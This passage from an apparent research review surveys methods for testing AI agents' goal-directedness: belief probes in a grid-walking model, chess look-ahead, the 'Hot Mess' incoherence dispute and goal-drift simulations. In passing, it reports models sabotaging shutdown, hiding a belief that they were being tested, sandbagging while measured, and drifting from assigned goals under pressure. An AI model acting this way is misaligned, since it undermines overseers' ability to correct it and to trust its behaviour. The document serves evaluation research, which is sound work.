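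A weak player who wants to win may also miss the checkmate and take the queen, so the tester needs evidence that the agent's skill is intact. One check is to give the agent a position where an equally long combination wins a queen, which an agent with either goal would play. Solving it shows that the agent can look far enough ahead, but not that it recognises checkmate. To check that, the tester could reward a copy of the agent only for checkmates and see whether it finds them after a few games. Changing as little as possible about the situation also helps. Langosco and colleagues illustrate a loss of skill with a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by altering the contrast. A test that also moved the coin would be hard to interpret.

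Finally, the tester varies details that should make no difference. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) scores agents on whether their action changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly rearranges a grid without making it harder. In chess, the tester can swap the colours, or mirror the board from left to right once neither side can castle. If the agent finds the checkmate as White but takes the queen in the same position as Black, neither the goal of winning nor the goal of capturing pieces explains both choices, and the tester has to consider that the agent may also be responding to colour.

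## Judging actions against the agent's own beliefs

In blindfold chess, a player hears the opponent's moves and has to remember the position. Suppose the player forgets that Black has a knight on f6 and takes a rook on d5 with the queen. On the real board this is a blunder, because the knight takes the queen. On the board the player remembers, it wins a rook for nothing. An observer who scores moves against the real board will mark the player down, and may conclude that the player isn't trying very hard to win. But the blunder came from a memory error, which a stronger desire to win would not have fixed.

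Everitt and colleagues' measure allows for such mistakes on average, because an agent that makes the same errors in separate tests gets a lower ceiling. It can't show whether a false belief caused a particular bad move. To show that, a tester has to learn what the agent believed at the time from something other than the move. Otherwise the tester could excuse any move by supposing the agent had in mind a board on which it was best, just as an observer who is free to choose how the agent plans can fit any behaviour to any goal. A tester can ask a human player what position they had in mind, and researchers can try to read a neural network's belief from its internal activity.

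### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square in as few steps as possible. Before each step, it received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square.

The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, and their wall density ranged from 0 (no inner walls) to 1 (a maze without loops). Arghal and colleagues made ten grids for each combination of width and density, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each. A search program found the shortest routes, and a move counted as optimal if it was the first step of one of them.

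The researchers had also tried hiding most of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. A much stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, but it didn't walk into walls. They therefore kept to fully visible grids. On these, an agent doesn't need to explore or remember anything, so a false belief about the grid has to come from misreading it.

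The model's moves were all optimal in grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% were optimal in the mazes. Accuracy also fell as the grids got larger, from 97.3% in the smallest to 78.7% in the largest. The added walls are unlikely to have weakened the model's pursuit of the goal.

The researchers then mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which left the shortest route equally long. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's accuracy or to how often it reached the goal. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout, but the comparison could miss a preference for one direction. If the goal was as likely to be on the left as on the right, mirroring would help a model that favoured going right in some grids and hurt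 it in as many others, so the average difference would be about zero.

Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves in these grids were optimal, and 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. In a third version, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

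Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games it read about in training. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent needs the key to open a door. A false belief could also produce the detour, since a model that thought there was a door ahead would be right to fetch the key.

### Rebuilding the agent's map

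To find out what the model took the grid to be, the researchers used probes, like those that earlier researchers had used to read the board from the Othello model. They worked as follows:

1. Give the model a grid, and record its internal activity at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before it starts to reason. The main results use layer 15, in the middle of the network.
2. Add the coordinates of one square to this record, and train a small network to predict whether that square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. (A further label marks squares outside the smaller grids.)
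3. For a new grid, run the trained probe on every square and keep the most probable label for each. The result is the decoded map.
4. Place the agent and the goal on the squares where the probe gives each the highest probability.
5. Find the shortest routes on this map, and check whether the model's actual move was the first step of one.

Suppose that this is the real grid, with a wall all around it:

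| open | open | goal |
|---|---|---|
| open | wall | wall |
| agent | open | open |

The only shortest route is up, up, right, right. The model goes right instead. It now needs five more moves to reach the goal, so the step was a mistake. But suppose the probe produces this map, in which one of the inner walls is missing:

| open | open | goal |
|---|---|---|
| open | wall | open |
| agent | open | open |

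On the decoded map, right, right, up, up also takes four moves, so going right was optimal. If that map shows what the model believed, the model misread the grid but then moved as an agent heading for the goal should. Going down would have hit the outer wall on both maps, so the decoded map would not have justified that move.

Arghal and colleagues call the share of mistakes that the decoded map excuses the recovery rate. If A\*(m) is the set of optimal moves on map m, it is

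$$\text{recovery} = P\left(a \in A^*(\text{decoded map}) \;\middle|\; a \notin A^*(\text{real grid})\right),$$

where a is the move the model made. Averaged over the five grid sizes, the rate was 57.9%. It varied a lot with the density of the walls.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
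| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The researchers conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy beliefs, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

### How much the map explains

Some of the recovered mistakes must be due to luck. If a decoded map had nothing to do with the model's beliefs but always allowed one optimal move out of four, about a quarter of the model's mistakes would still be optimal on that map by chance. With two optimal moves, as is common in open grids, about half would be. So the 37.4% recovered in mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, is not very impressive. A tester could measure the effect of luck by scoring the model's moves against maps decoded from other grids.

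A bigger problem is that the real grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, and the map did better only at a density of 0.4. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, the map should have predicted its moves at least as well. Arghal and colleagues also found that between 61.1% and 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. The model evidently had information about the grid that the probe missed.

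(They also report that 83.9% of moves were optimal on both maps, which is hard to interpret, since it is more than the 82.5% that were optimal on the decoded map alone.)

The probe labelled only about 70% of squares correctly, and it was poor at walls, which matter most in a maze. It usually placed the goal and the agent near their real positions, on average less than two steps away even in the largest grids, but it tended to give the same label to several neighbouring squares. Arghal and colleagues trained it on the real contents of the grids, so its errors could come from the model's representation of the grid or from the probe's decoding of that representation. Another complication is that the map comes from activity before the model reasons, but the model chooses its move afterwards. Probes trained on activity from after the reasoning got about 60% of squares right, compared with 75%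 before, perhaps because by then the network mostly represents its next move.

The researchers think that picking one square each for the goal and the agent hides the model's uncertainty, so they also scored moves against the three, five or ten most probable positions of each. With this scoring, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the real grid did across sizes and densities. The model may have been planning while uncertain of both positions, but the looser scoring could also explain the better fit. If the candidate goals lie on every side of the agent, every direction leads towards one of them, and even a random walker would look goal-directed. The improvement would be stronger evidence of planning under uncertainty if random moves did not gain as much from the same scoring.

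### Reading a fact and using it

A probe shows that someone can work out a fact from a network's activity, but even a perfectly accurate probe would not prove that the model uses the map. Similarly, a detective could work out where a driver has been from receipts in the car that the driver never looks at.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes two ways to check whether a network uses the information it contains. Researchers can erase the information and see whether the network's behaviour gets worse, which tests whether the network needs it. Or they can copy the relevant activity from a run on one input into a run on another, a technique called activation patching, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The Othello model passed a similar test when changes to its internal board changed the moves it predicted.

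A probe can read information from a network that the network makes little use of. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could read a measure of distance from networks trained on sequences of brackets, but erasing the part of the activity that the probe relied on did much less damage than erasing a random part of the same size. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this mismatch and its opposite in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activity for an object could change the network's answer even though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but patching no longer had any effect.

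Arghal and colleagues tried patching on their grid walker, copying activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on another. They used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal moves in common, and kept only pairs where the model moved correctly in both. Copying activity at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying it at all layers at once did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. This shows much less than a single-layer change would have, because replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is close to giving it the other grid.

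The researchers suggest that the information is spread over many layers, so that changing one makes no difference. The model may also not rely on a stored map at all, since the grid stays in the prompt and the model can reread it. Either way, the experiment leaves open whether the map that makes 57.9% of the mistakes look reasonable helped cause them.

### Looking ahead in chess

The evidence that a network uses the information researchers have read from it is stronger in chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a trained network with a hand-written search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They removed the search and kept only the part of the network that proposes moves, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They wanted to know whether this part considers its own future moves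 or only recognises promising patterns.

The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black's only reply is to take it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although nothing happens on that square for two more turns.

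Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity for one square into the run on the original position. When that square was the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example), copying its activity in one of the later layers was enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the one they had altered and the destination of the first move, would typically have cut it only to about 37%.

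They also found a component that often carries information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

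The puzzles were unusually favourable to look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network does consider several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position.

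Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the network plays the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final output was a different move. All the signs of look-ahead were still present. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

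The network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. Unlike the blindfold player's mistake, then, this one can't be excused by a false belief about the position. However, the network doesn't compare those two estimates when it proposes a move, so it is a bit like a player who would recognise the better position if someone set up both on a board. The network seems to have rejected a solution it had already found because of a habit of playing safe, which works well in most games.

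### Reading goals and plans

A map does not show where the agent intends to go. Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves in the grid. The best version predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time from the model's activity after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from its activity before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to predict. From the activity before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, far more often than the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too rarely for a tester to learn what the agent was planning.

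Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with code. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct a list of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome, and looked for the next task in its internal activity. They found it in the output of 122 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. They fed this output into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way, which produced a description in plain English. Descriptions of the output at the end of the preceding line matched the code the model went on to write about 60% of the time. The match rose to over 90% once the model had indented the new line, three tokens before the code for the task began.

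Sen Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. When they copied it from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in C++ up to 96% of the time. In another experiment, with a wider set of 250 heads, they changed which task list the heads read, and the model switched to the task on the other list in about 94% of cases. They think the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written so far to work out what remains to be done, rather than storing its current goal. If GPT-OSS-20B treats its grid the same way, that would help explain why changing its activity at one layer had no effect.

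The method read out the next item on a list the user had supplied, which is very different from finding an aim that nobody gave the model. It was also less reliable outside code. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, the readout identified the rule in only 36.2% of cases on average. The rate was above 80% for antonyms and below 20% for translation into Spanish or German.

Anthropic has developed a more general tool for its own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction means the description must have captured something about the activity, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. While auditing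 Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a belief can change how a tester should interpret an action. A model that breaks into a computer because it thinks the computer is simulated has made a different mistake from one that knows the computer is real.

Developers may come to depend more on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so testers who read only the written reasoning may miss more of what a model is thinking. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

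## Checking whether pursuit is steady across runs and over long tasks

A belief or plan read from a network's activity describes the agent at one moment, but an agent that pursues a goal should still be pursuing it later. If a chess agent gives up its queen to force checkmate, a tester will want to know whether it would do so again from the same position, and whether it plays to win throughout a long game.

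An agent can pass either check and fail the other. The engine that flips a coin before each game to decide whether to play as Stockfish or Worstfish keeps one aim throughout each game, but that aim may change from one game to the next. Another agent might start every game by attacking the king and finish it by collecting pawns, so it behaves similarly across games but changes its aim within each one. A tester has to run several games to detect the first problem and watch a whole game to detect the second.

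### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to study how AI systems fail. A system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The researchers gave models each task at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of its individual answers around that average.

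For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other option. Let f be the model's answer in one run, written the same way, and f̄ its average over all runs. With squared error,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

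Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is variance. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. A model that always answers B never varies, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers A half the time and otherwise spreads its answers evenly over B, C and D. Each wrong answer costs 2, because it has a 0 where there should be a 1 and a 1 where there should be a 0, so the average error is 1. The model's average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which gives

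$$\text{bias}^2 = \left(1-\tfrac12\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac16\right)^2 = \tfrac13.$$

The other two thirds of the error is variance, so the error-incoherence is about 0.67. The table adds two more models.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, otherwise evenly spread | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
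| A 90% of the time, otherwise evenly spread | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The model that is nearly always right scores highest, well above the one that guesses. A model that gives the right answer with probability p and spreads the remaining probability evenly scores 1 − 2(1 − p)/3, which approaches 1 as p approaches 1.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and multiple-choice questions about safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, they recorded which automated tests the repaired code passed in each of 30 runs. Their main multiple-choice results use a version of the split based on logarithms, but they report similar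 patterns with squared error.

On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer runs varied much more. The same was true when SWE-bench runs with many actions were compared with runs with few.

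This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A long run may often mean that the model has run into difficulty. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and retry a step 30 times.

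Model size had mixed effects. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest fifth of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose noisily with size. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. In a synthetic experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

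Hägele and colleagues also include a survey from a blog post by their co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023). The post proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In the survey, four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five other people ranked all the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

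These rankings are weak evidence about steady pursuit because the raters had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. A company with many products is hard to describe by one simple goal but may still pursue all its goals efficiently. Someone who keeps making the same resolution and breaking it is incoherent in a more damaging way. We can't tell from a ranking that combines the two which kind of incoherence the raters had in mind.

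### The dispute over the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that consistent error can come from inability as well as from a wrong aim. The smallest networks in the synthetic experiment made large systematic errors because they couldn't follow the path to the target, and there is no reason to suspect that they had a different target. The beginner who falls into the same trap every game is a similar case.

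RobertM also imagines a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001. This model is rarely wrong, but its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. Either score alone is of little use to someone worried about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

A commenter partly defends the measure, arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal is pursuing something definite and should usually err in the same direction. Scattered errors would then be some evidence against such a goal. RobertM answers that a system hiding its aims would behave well and look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring. The commenter's argument seems sound for systems that behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, but testers often can't be sure that a system does.

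Another commenter points out that the best policy is sometimes random. A poker player who always bluffs with the same hands is easy to beat, so a strong player varies which hands they bluff with. This isn't a problem for GPQA, where each question has one right answer, but it would be if the measure were applied to moves in a game like poker.

A reply on behalf of Hägele and colleagues conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* had used plain "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues explain that they care mainly about what errors look like rather than how often they occur, so the nearly perfect model's high score, which had drawn a complaint, is intended. They now describe the relationship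 between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, but still consider their results some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the paper's conclusion. A second post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that a single score lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

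The most serious criticism of the results on model size came later, in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that when each answer is a single letter, the logarithmic version of the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small model gives the same wrong answer to five questions every time and gets each of the other five right in eight runs. It gives 60 wrong answers, 10 of which differ from its usual ones, so it scores about 0.17. The larger model gets the first five questions right every time and each of the others right in nine runs. All 5 of its wrong answers differ from its usual ones, so it scores about 1, roughly six times as high as the small model, even though it departs from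 its usual answers half as often.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the original data, such as how often two runs on the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. So the larger models were more consistent, and the rise in error-incoherence may come largely from how the score is built.

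The finding that incoherence rises with reasoning length is better supported. Accuracy fell on questions with long reasoning, but more mistakes alone would lower the incoherence score, as the table of four models shows. The finding therefore doesn't follow from harder tasks bringing more mistakes, although one commenter thought it obviously did. RobertM also accepts that the paper could have honestly reported that incoherence increases with the length of the task.

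A high score suggests that a model's errors on a task don't come from one wrong aim that it follows in every run. It doesn't suggest that the model is trying half-heartedly, since a keen beginner who slips up in a different way each game would also score high. A low score fits even more explanations. The sandbagger, the beginner with one blind spot and the agent with a fixed bad habit all repeat their errors, and telling them apart takes an estimate of ability or a change of situation. The measure also can't detect steadiness within a run. If Stockfish always wins and Worstfish always loses, the coin-flipping engine scores 0.5 against the goal of winning, even though it keeps the same aim throughout each game.

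### Answers that contradict each other

Even a perfectly steady agent may answer differently from one run to the next. Graham and colleagues discuss two reasons, ambiguity and indifference. For ambiguity, they cite an experiment in which models had to work through some problems but also allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that most of this behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority. For indifference, they cite tests that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

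To reduce both, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

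$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the number of equally common positions that would give the same spread. The 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question.

Some models that researchers had trained to misbehave did far worse. Earlier work had found that a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code was misaligned in many other ways. This model averaged about 2.4 positions, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. Another model, which earlier researchers had described as taking on the persona of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A habit of bringing up Hitler explains this better than a persona with goals of its own. The insecure-code model had also lost some mathematical ability, so part of its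 inconsistency could be due to lack of skill, but most of the other models trained to misbehave were inconsistent without any such loss.

The rate of bad answers alone would have hidden all this. A model that gives a power-seeking answer in 30% of runs may have a power-seeking goal that it usually conceals, or it may have no settled view. Checking whether the answers could belong to one agent is sensible before attributing a goal to the model. But this check only covers what the model says in short conversations, and consistent answers there don't guarantee consistent behaviour over a task with hundreds of steps.

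### A fund manager under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it in a simulated investment firm. A language model manages the firm's portfolio, and at each step, which represents one quarter, it can look up, buy and sell stocks. Its assigned goal is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each available stock serves only one of these goals.

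The pressure comes from messages, none of which contains an explicit instruction to change the goal. An agent that is supposed to cut emissions might read that competitors are earning more, or receive an email from a pension fund that needs higher returns. Unrelated technical questions also interrupt it. If it gives in, it then reads news praising the firm's new strategy.

The researchers scored drift against a baseline run, in which the same model has the same goal but no pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that serve its goal, then

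$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \varphi_{\text{baseline}} - \varphi_{\text{pressure}}).$$

An agent that invests 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, applies when the agent starts with the wrong stocks and has to sell them. It compares the share of those stocks left at the end with the share in the baseline.

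Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds each. After 30 steps under pressure, models told simply to maximise profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. The two stronger models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply in every case.

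The high scores may overstate how unsteady the models were. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or avoiding harm, which developers train models to care about. If an agent's instructions mention profit once and it then reads repeated reports of contaminated groundwater, it could reasonably conclude that the firm would want it to take some notice. Clearer instructions made that conclusion unreasonable, and the models then drifted little.

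In the harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, then notice for itself when the firm had reached a certain size and switch to cutting emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the ten steps after it. All the models drifted more after a longer first phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, including those with pressure added, and only rarely failed to sell the old ones. In general, the models failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch, but it kept more of the wrong ones as the first phase got longer.

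### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They replaced the cumulative score with one that shows the portfolio at a given moment,

$$\mathrm{GD}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t},$$

where S is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total. An agent can therefore drift and return to 0. With everything in the right stocks the score is 0, and with everything in the wrong ones it is 1. An agent that left all its money in cash would score 0.5, the same as one that split it evenly, so a middling score doesn't have to mean divided aims.

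Under the original pressure, all the newer models pursued profit for 30 steps with only small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps and drift, and gave the whole transcript to a newer model that took over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason before acting did better. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When GPT-4o mini's transcript included a 32-step first phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to a score of 0 within ten steps.

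A model that kept to its goal in its own work therefore didn't necessarily do so when it took over someone else's work. Models' willingness to obey their developers' instructions over a user's didn't predict whether they would, either. Qwen3-235B did fairly well when a user's message directly contradicted the assigned goal, but it was among the worst at recovering from inherited drift. The standard and reasoning versions of Gemini mostly followed the user when the user's message and the goal conflicted.

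In a second simulation, the agent had to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressured it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent made. Most models recovered from inherited drift much better than in the first simulation, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from an agent that had drifted under pressure. The researchers think this may be because the task was simpler, and they also mention the models' own values. An agent that moves a dying uninsured patient up the queue has departed from its assigned goal, but it may be steadily pursuing another one.

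These tests used older models and tasks that are short by today's standards, and each involved only two goals. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it.

### Forgetting, failing skill and drift

In a long context, a model may stop taking into account an instruction that is far back. To test this explanation for drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This kept the instruction just as far back but removed the agent's history of pursuing profit. Drift was much lower for every model, except for Haiku's failure to sell, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause.

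The researchers suspected that the models were copying their own earlier behaviour. In another version of the experiment, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's past replies with random strings. The more of these strings a model had seen, the higher its drift score, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The score also has a weakness, because an agent that answers with gibberish buys no stocks and so counts as having drifted completely.

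Asking the agent about its goal helps too. At the end of each run with both a switch and pressure, Arike and colleagues asked the model what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini could have lost track of its original instructions, or it could have adopted the new goal while still able to state the old one. A tester could tell these apart by also asking what the original instructions were. If the model quotes them correctly and still names profit as its goal, it hasn't lost track of them.

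Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes an agent whose intention has dropped out of its context from one that still has the intention but applies it to the wrong object. The study used a game-playing agent whose plan is stored outside the language model. With the store switched off, the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step in the two runs where this could be measured, but it did not start aiming at wrong objects. That plan was the one the complete system would have made, and the agent never saw it, so the result mostly confirms that an agent won't follow a plan it doesn't have. None of the 52 runs completed a level of any game, so they provide little evidence about how drift affects success.

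Some of Menon and colleagues' models clearly remembered the goal. After a switch from emissions to profit, they put each new quarter's budget into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones, partly because of how they understood the task. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held. For most other models, the clearer prompt made little or no difference.

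The remaining possible explanation is a lack of skill. The baseline run corrects for an agent that picks stocks badly even when nothing distracts it. But the baseline agent starts with no stocks, so its run doesn't show whether it could sell a large portfolio of the wrong ones. A tester could check by giving the drifted agent's portfolio and instructions, but not its history, to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy sells the wrong stocks at once, the model has the skill, at least in a short context. The tester could then give a second copy the same portfolio after a long, irrelevant history, to see whether length alone makes the skill fail.

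Adding a third kind of stock, both unprofitable and polluting, would also help. With only two kinds, every mistake looks like a move towards the competing goal. An agent that is getting worse at the task should buy some of this third kind too, whereas one that has drifted from cutting emissions to making money should avoid it as carefully as it did at the start.

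## Whether greater capability brings steadier pursuit of goals

In Everitt and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-4o was almost flawless at building a given arrangement of blocks, but in the full task it used less of its skill than some weaker builders used of theirs. A more capable agent might not leave such a gap. For instance, the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested as fund managers kept to their goal under pressure that had made older models drift from theirs. If ability and steady pursuit tend to grow together, a developer who finds that today's agent is skilled but doesn't fully apply its skill to its goal can't assume the same of its successor.

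### Reaching a target despite obstacles

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares responded to the claim that language models had turned out not to want very much. He said this was more or less the same fact as their weakness at long tasks. Large engineering projects run into unforeseen problems, he argued, and an agent that changed its goal after each problem would rarely achieve the one it started with. An agent that reliably finishes such projects must therefore keep returning to some target.

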